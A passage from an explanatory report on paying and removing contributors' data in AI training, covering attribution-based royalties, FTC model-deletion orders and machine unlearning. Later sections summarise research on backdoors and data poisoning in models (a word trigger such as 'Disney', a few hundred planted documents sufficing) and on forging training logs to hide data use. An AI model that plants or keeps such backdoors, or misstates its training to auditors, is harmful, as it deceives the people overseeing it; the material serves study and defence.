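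The payments would depend heavily on how a society turned scores into money. Suppose an AI-generated song earns £100, and the software gives three older songs influence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Dividing the money in proportion to the scores gives their owners £37.50, £33.33 and £29.17. But if any two pop songs score about 0.6 because they share a style, the society might subtract 0.6 from each score first. The owners would then get £50, £33.33 and £16.67. The third owner's payment falls by over 40%, although the software and the songs are the same.

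Changing the software could matter even more, since attribution methods often disagree. A music society might have to choose between software that compares melodies and software that compares the sound of recordings, and its choice could move money from songwriters to performers. Societies could have two providers score the same songs and publish how much each member's payment would differ. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that rights holders need records to audit payments, and this comparison would make those records more useful.

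McBrearty argues in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance* (2026) that scoring influence makes no sense from a copyright standpoint, though he thinks it might become standard practice anyway. Copyright protects a particular melody or lyric, and musicians have always been free to learn from each other's styles. But a licence is a contract, so the parties can agree to pay for influence even where the law doesn't require it. The scores would be much weaker evidence against a company that hadn't agreed to such a licence.

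### A reasonable fee without a contract

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would make companies pay without an agreement or any measure of influence. Their analogy to a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger depends on the doctor never having waived payment. But a homeowner who installs security cameras can't bill the neighbours for making the street safer, because she chose to go ahead without asking them to pay. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue that writers made no such choice about AI training, especially if they wrote before anyone expected it to be possible.

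Professionals normally expect payment for their work, so the novelist would qualify. People who post on personal blogs might not, since a court could more easily find that they had waived payment. This would limit the number of claims, but whether someone expected payment has little to do with how valuable their work is to the model. A chatbot may learn something from a hobbyist's repair guide that no professional has written down.

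The fee would be what the two sides would have agreed to if they could have negotiated, so it would be low enough for the company to go on training. An author could therefore collect a fee but not stop the company from using her work, whereas under copyright law a court can grant her an injunction.

The fee would not depend on whether a company had used a particular book, so missing records would not defeat a claim. The novelist would no longer have to prove that the company used the book, which is the hardest thing to prove, but the court would lack the list of books that let the Anthropic settlement divide a fixed sum. Without such a list, a judge hearing the novelist's claim could not know how many other writers were entitled to a fee, and so could not tell what the company could afford to pay each of them.

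Redundancy makes the price even harder to set. In the earlier example, a developer negotiating with A alone would refuse to pay anything, because B could supply equivalent data. If A and B negotiated together, the developer would pay up to 10. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan admit that imagining such a contract is "a highly speculative endeavor". In the doctor's case, a court can look up what other doctors charge, and the whole benefit goes to one patient. But a model's value comes from many writers, and most of it can't be assigned to any one of them. The proposal would work better if a collecting society negotiated one fee for all its members, though the society would need its own rule for dividing the money.

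An American court may dismiss the claim as pre-empted by federal copyright law before deciding how much the contributor is owed. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that building a model has three stages: collecting the data, training the model and producing outputs. They accept that copyright governs the first and third. But they argue that training does not reproduce, adapt or distribute a work, so a claim to be paid for the labour that went into it falls outside copyright.

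Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan rely on *ML Genius v Google* (2022), in which a website that transcribed song lyrics argued unsuccessfully that it was protecting its investment of time and labour. They think later claimants can learn from the decision how to word a better complaint. That seems optimistic, because a court is likely to look at the substance of the novelist's complaint, which is that a company used her text without permission. Training also requires a copy of the text, and the judge who first heard the Anthropic case treated training on books as a copyright question when he held that it was lawful. If federal law permits a company to train on a book without paying, a state-law fee for the same training looks very much like a replacement for the right that Congress withheld.

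Their fallback is to leave the claim within copyright and use the idea of a reasonable fee to guide the remedy. A court that found infringement would then order payment instead of stopping the model. This avoids pre-emption, but it only helps authors who can win a copyright claim.

### Three contributors under four rules

To compare the rules in money, suppose each unit of value in the earlier example is worth £100, so the data is worth £1,200. A supplies two long books with 600,000 tokens in total, B supplies six short ones with 300,000, and C supplies two with 100,000. A's and B's books are still equivalent for the developer's purposes.

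The licence prices are based on the assumptions that granting a licence costs a contributor nothing and that each negotiation splits the developer's gain equally. If A and B negotiate together, they divide the fee equally among the registered names. The last column shows the total B receives if it also submits a copy of all its books under a second name and nobody notices.

| Rule | A | B | C | B with a second name |
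|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of books | £240 | £720 | £240 | £1,029 |
| Volume in tokens | £720 | £360 | £120 | £554 |
| Shapley value | £500 | £500 | £200 | £667 |
| Licences, everyone negotiating alone | £0 | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| Licences, A and B negotiating together | £250 | £250 | £100 | £333 |

A would do best under payment by volume, and B and C would do best under payment by count. The Shapley value is the only one of these rules that divides the whole £1,200 according to what the data adds. It also requires the most evidence, because the developer would have to find the value of all eight combinations, whereas a count requires only a list of books.

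In the licence rows, the developer keeps at least half the value. A and B get nothing when they negotiate alone, even though the developer would lose £1,000 if both refused. This gives authors a strong reason to join a collecting society, which matters more to them than the choice of attribution software.

Copying is profitable under every rule except separate licences, so any scheme has to recognise when the same work appears twice. The Anthropic settlement used copyright registration numbers for this. One claimant objected that multiple claim numbers made the list unclear, and the judge replied that the registration numbers gave a definite count of works. Registration numbers work for exact duplicates with official records, but they would not catch a supplier who paid for a thousand machine-written paraphrases of B's books and registered each one as new.

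## Removing a contributor's data from a model

Some contributors would rather have their data removed from the model than receive a share of the money. Removing someone's data also lets a developer test how the model's behaviour changes without it. American regulators have usually avoided having to separate one source's data from the rest by making companies destroy the whole model.

### Orders to destroy whole models

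Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to destroy any models "developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, which included ordinary pictures of their faces. The company also had to confirm the destruction under penalty of perjury. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Everalbum reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models.

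Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* gives the usual reason for destroying the whole model, which is that a company can't fully remove the data while keeping an algorithm trained on it.

The FTC (2022) then announced a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected children's data without proper parental consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that model deletion might become a standard penalty even where the use of models "is not the real issue".

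Margot Kaminski, reviewing two law articles in Jotwell in 2025, lists further orders against Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, also had to tell other companies that had received its data to delete their models. One of the articles, by Christina Lee, argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies, which are taking away the product of unlawful data and withdrawing a harmful product from use, as in a recall. A recall requires evidence of a recurring danger but no finding about anyone's data, so a regulator could recall the leaking chatbot before anyone had identified the supplier.

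The other article, by Wilf-Townsend, criticises the FTC's approach as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any unlawful data is enough to require deletion of the whole model. He argues that courts should ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, and whether a milder remedy such as unlearning would be enough. Kaminski replies that asking about value would bring back the valuation problems that deletion avoids. Those problems are serious because different payment rules can give the same contributor very different sums.

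The FTC may now be losing interest in the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai. The announced terms forbid OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but don't require anyone to delete anything. On the same day, the FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem", according to Law360. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, told the agency in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Nobody knows whether other companies still have models derived from them.

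### Retraining at a lower price

Unlearning is exact if it results in a model that training without the data could equally well have produced. The obvious method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a version that requires less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

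The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by voting or averaging. Within each shard, the developer divides the data into slices, trains on the first slice and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights), then trains on the first two and saves another, and so on. To remove a document, the developer returns to the last checkpoint saved before training included that document's slice, and repeats the later training without the document. The other shards' models were not trained on the document, so they don't need retraining.

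Suppose the original training costs £1 million and uses ten shards with four slices each. Training one shard's model costs £100,000. The four stages of that training use one, two, three and four slices, so they cost £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000.

| Slice that contains the document | Stages to repeat | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| First | All four | £100,000 |
| Second | Second, third and fourth | £90,000 |
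| Third | Third and fourth | £70,000 |
| Fourth | Fourth | £40,000 |

Removing a single document from a random place in the training data costs £75,000 on average, compared with £1 million for full retraining. But if a novelist has 50 short stories scattered at random, almost every shard will contain some of them, usually in an early slice, and removing them all will cost about £950,000. It would cost £40,000 if the developer had put all 50 in the last slice of one shard. SISA therefore makes it cheap to remove a contributor's data only if the developer sorted the data by contributor before training and correctly guessed who would later ask for removal. The developer must also find any copies of the stories that came from other sources.

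SISA usually reduces quality too, because each model learns from only a tenth of the data and combining ten weak models doesn't fully make up for that. Bourtoule and colleagues reported that SISA removed data 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining on two fairly simple datasets, but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image task.

Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for a single large model. The developer saves checkpoints often, returns to the last one saved before the disputed source was used, and resumes training on clean data. How much training this saves again depends on the order of the data. If n documents are placed at random in the run, the first appears on average after a fraction 1/(n + 1) of it. A single document appears on average halfway through, but the first of 50 stories appears after about 2%, so the developer would have to repeat about 98% of the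 training. The procedure suits a backdoor planted during fine-tuning much better, because the developer probably still has the model from before that stage.

### Editing the finished weights

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead of repeating the training. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs the training rule backwards on the data to forget:

new weights = old weights + η × gradient of the loss on the data to forget

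The earlier one-weight model shows the main difficulty with gradient ascent, which is that nothing in the method stops it at the weight retraining would give. The model trained on A's example, whose right answer is 4, and B's, whose right answer is 0, and ended at a weight of 2. Retraining without A would give 0. Gradient ascent on A's example, with the same step size of one half, moves the weight from 2 to 1, then past 0 to −0.5, then to −2.75, and each step is bigger than the last.

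Developers usually add ordinary training on the data they want to keep. In the one-weight model, if B's example counts five times as much as A's and the steps are small, the weight settles at −1. It no longer diverges, but it still doesn't reach the value that retraining would have given.

Preference-based methods come from a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. A developer can make the text to be forgotten the worse answer and a reply such as "I don't know" the better one. Negative preference optimisation, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only the worse answers. Let r be the probability the model now gives the text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The method multiplies each step of gradient ascent by

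2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where β is a setting the developer chooses. At the start r is 1 and the step has its full size. With β at 1, the step has shrunk to a fifth of that by the time the text is a ninth as likely as before. This makes the model much less likely to collapse, but a model can give a text a low probability for many reasons besides never having seen it.

Some of the faster methods also take much longer to delete some data than other data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that a hostile user could exploit this by supplying data designed to be slow to delete.

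### How to tell whether the data has gone

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) explains why a high loss on the removed data is a bad measure of success. If a developer removes every picture of a horse, the model should fail on horses, but if the developer removes only a few at random, it should still recognise the removed pictures because it learned from similar ones. The goal is to match what a model retrained without the removed data would do, which the developer usually doesn't know.

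Researchers often check whether unlearning worked by using membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data. If the test wrongly flags 1% of texts the model never saw, it should flag only 1% of the texts the model has properly unlearned. But a good test can require training hundreds of extra models, and a weak one may miss remaining traces of the data.

Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a cheaper test, which resembles the random line on the novelist's copyright page. They add faint random noise to some training images and keep a record of it. After training and unlearning, they calculate how the model's loss on each original image would change if its pixels changed. Call that gradient g, the recorded noise ξ and the strength of the noise ε. The score for the image is

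g · ξ / (ε × length of g)

If the model has no connection with the noise, these scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they average 0.1 over 1,000 images after unlearning. The standard error is about 0.03, so the average is more than three standard errors above zero, and the model probably still carries traces of the noise. This test needs only one training run.

The researchers applied eight approximate methods to image classifiers and language models, and gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples. Besides the noise, they used poison that lowered overall accuracy, poison that made the model misclassify one chosen image, and a backdoor triggered by a word such as "Disney". No method removed the effects of every type of poison, even with a fairly large computing budget. The researchers conclude that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer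 little advantage over retraining.

One likely reason, at least for backdoors, is that many methods rely partly on further training on clean data. If the trigger never appears in that data, the training is unlikely to change how the model responds to it.

*MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the developer has found all the poisoned data, and reports that the success of unlearning varies widely with the type of attack. One method kept an image classifier accurate when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures, but not when unlearning 5,000.

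### Knowledge that returns

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on the others. The facts were unrelated, so learning some should not have helped with the rest. But for facts from pretraining, accuracy on the rest returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

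However, when they taught a model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, they could not recover the birthdays. Many unlearning tests use invented facts, so their results may overstate how well the methods work on books from the pretraining data.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained an unlearned model on general information about the Harry Potter series, and it began to output memorised text from the books word for word. If the novelist's publisher had agreed to unlearning as a settlement, a customer who fine-tuned the chatbot on reviews of her novels might cause it to output text from the novels again.

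In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model to imitate another model that had never learned the unwanted material. This is an ideal form of unlearning if only outputs count, because the target is the behaviour of a model trained without the data. But a little further training brought the unwanted ability back.

To remove an ability that remained hidden after unlearning, researchers trained a new student model, starting from random weights, on the unlearned model's outputs. The student copied the behaviour but not the hidden ability. This fits the earlier finding that hidden traits usually pass from teacher to student only when both start from the same weights. A version that needs less computing power adds noise to the old weights instead of starting again. In tests on language and arithmetic, the strongest setting produced a model as resistant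 to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% of the computing power of retraining, so where retraining costs £1 million, it would save at most £400,000.

Leaving data out from the start also works well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, more than ten times better than the methods applied after training. A developer is therefore in a much better position if it learns of a dispute before training.

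### The same weights from different data

Even exact removal is hard to prove to an outsider. Suppose someone trains the one-weight model on two examples that both have the right answer 2, instead of A's 4 and B's 0. A's and B's gradients averaged −2 at the first update, and the new examples each have a gradient of −2, so the update is the same. The averages also match at every later step, and the model again ends at 2. Even someone who saw every weight along the way couldn't tell which data produced the model.

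Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that something similar is possible with real networks, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. In the record of a training run, they found each update that had used a disputed item and replaced its batch with one from the remaining data that had nearly the same average gradient. This produced a forged log that omits the disputed item but still leads to almost the same weights. An auditor has to tolerate small differences because the same program can give slightly different results on different computers.

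A developer that trained on an item could therefore deny it, or claim to have deleted the item's influence without changing any weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure the developer follows, and that an auditor has to check that procedure because the weights alone can't prove that unlearning took place.

The argument is strongest for data that has close substitutes. A developer can probably find other pictures of dogs that change a classifier in the same way as one disputed picture. But if a chatbot reproduces three pages of the novelist's book, the forged batches would have to train it to reproduce those pages, and only quotations or copies of the book are likely to do that.

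An auditor can also demand an exact match. Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2023) proved that none of the checkpoints they examined could have come from a different batch if the numbers had to agree exactly. Earlier methods had classed the same checkpoints as forgeable because they allowed small errors, which grew noticeably as training continued. To use this defence, a developer must record its software, hardware and random seeds in enough detail for someone else to repeat the run exactly.

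If the developer gives a third party hashes of its batches during training, it can't rewrite the log once a dispute begins. Utsunomiya and colleagues also propose cryptographic proofs that a restricted work was not in the training data, which would let an auditor check this without seeing the rest of the data. A proof based on exact file hashes would miss a copy with one changed comma, so it would also need a search for near-duplicates.

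A developer cannot use logs to prove that it has destroyed every copy of the old model. The Everalbum order dealt with this by requiring a sworn statement and allowing the FTC to inspect records and interview staff.

### Removal as evidence

A removal test measures the leave-one-out effect directly if the developer retrains the model without the contributor's data, and estimates it if the developer uses an approximate method. Suppose an expert wants to know whether a chatbot learned the novelist's invented slang from her books. The chatbot uses the slang in 60% of its crime stories before unlearning her books, and in 10% afterwards. The expert repeats the test on a fresh copy of the chatbot, unlearning the same amount of text by another detective novelist, and the rate falls from 60% to 55%. Five of the 50 percentage points lost in the first test are therefore probably general damage from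 the method, and the other 45 may be due to her books.

An approximate method can make this figure too low or too high. In the one-weight model, the true effect of A's example is 2. An expert who stops gradient ascent after one step will report an effect of 1, and one who stops after two will report 2.5. As with any attribution method, the expert should make this choice before seeing the results. The court should also ask for evidence from smaller models that the method gives roughly the same answer as retraining.

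Forgetting can be less exact if the expert needs only the direction of the change. Shan and colleagues' tool for poisoned classifiers uses approximate forgetting, but it only has to detect whether forgetting a cluster makes the mistake less likely. A method can pass that test and still leave too much of the poison's effect in the model to be an acceptable remedy.

SISA could provide the clearest evidence of how one contributor's data affected a model's behaviour. If each contributor had a separate shard, the developer could switch off the model trained on one contributor's shard and immediately see how the combined system would have behaved without that data. But this works only for a system built that way, and few contributors supply enough data on their own to train a useful model.

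### When nothing changes

If the chatbot still plots detective stories well after the expert removes the novelist's books, the books may have had no effect on its plots, other novels may also have taught it the same skill, or the unlearning may have failed. The expert can check for failure by testing a behaviour that almost certainly depends on the books, such as the use of her slang. If the slang disappears and the plots stay good, the unlearning probably worked, and the chatbot doesn't need her books for its plots. The expert could then remove other writers' novels as well until the plots got worse, but that would measure the contribution of the whole group.

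A null result is especially misleading when the data is poisoned. Suppose a supplier planted 1,250 documents and the company has found 1,000 of them. It removes those and retrains, but the backdoor still works because 250 documents remain, and that number was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The supplier could cite this result as evidence that the 1,000 documents were harmless.

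Retraining is the gold standard for removing known data but, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) write in *Potion*, unidentified poison reintroduces the trigger into the new model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports this problem in experiments where 1% of the training data was manipulated. The harm remained even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained without them.

Selective synaptic dampening, an approximate method, can do better. It finds the weights that matter much more to the data to be forgotten than to the rest, and shrinks them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed one kind of image backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned data, presumably because the other 90% relied on the same weights. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

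This could be a very useful repair for the company with the leaking chatbot, but it would be poor evidence against one supplier. If several suppliers' documents support the backdoor and the method disables it, the method will appear to work whichever supplier's documents the expert starts from.

### Whether removal cures the copying

Utsunomiya and colleagues argued in April 2026 that unlearning cannot cure an unlawful copy, because a developer infringes at the moment it saves an unlicensed copy. In their argument, this holds even if the unlearned model gives exactly the same outputs as one retrained without the work. They accept that deletion may reduce the damages, just as returning stolen property may reduce a thief's sentence without undoing the theft.

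They also argue that the developer keeps an advantage after deletion, because it avoided the cost of a licence and reached the market sooner. In a 1990 trade secrets case, an American court recognised that an injunction could take away such a "head start". If deletion were the only penalty, developers would have little reason to ask first. Suppose a licence costs £1 million, and a developer that copies without one has a 30% chance of having to pay £2 million. The expected penalty is £600,000, so copying is cheaper.

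Much of this is convincing if the original copying was unlawful, though American judges have not always accepted that copying for training is unlawful. But a developer can admit that deletion doesn't erase the past and still object to the destruction of its model. Damages deal with past copying. A court deciding what the developer may do next can consider whether a milder remedy, such as unlearning, would protect the author. Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, thinks destruction would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. A court could cancel the developer's head start by making it pay the licence fee it avoided, or by stopping it from selling the model for a few months.

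This reply is much stronger for a developer that has retrained the model than for one that has used an approximate method. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that the author's expression may remain recoverable from the weights even when the outputs show no trace of it. The experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues gives that argument some support, because their model kept a hidden ability even though it imitated a model that had never been trained on the data. American copyright law lets a court order the destruction of articles used to reproduce unlawful copies. An author who could recover her book from an "unlearned" model would therefore have a good reason to ask for more than unlearning.

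Removal tests may matter most when the court calculates how much the developer owes. Disgorgement covers only the profits attributable to the wrong, so if the chatbot sells just as well after retraining without the novelist's books, the developer will argue that it earned nothing from them. She would then do better to claim the licence fee it should have paid, because that fee doesn't depend on how her books affected the model.
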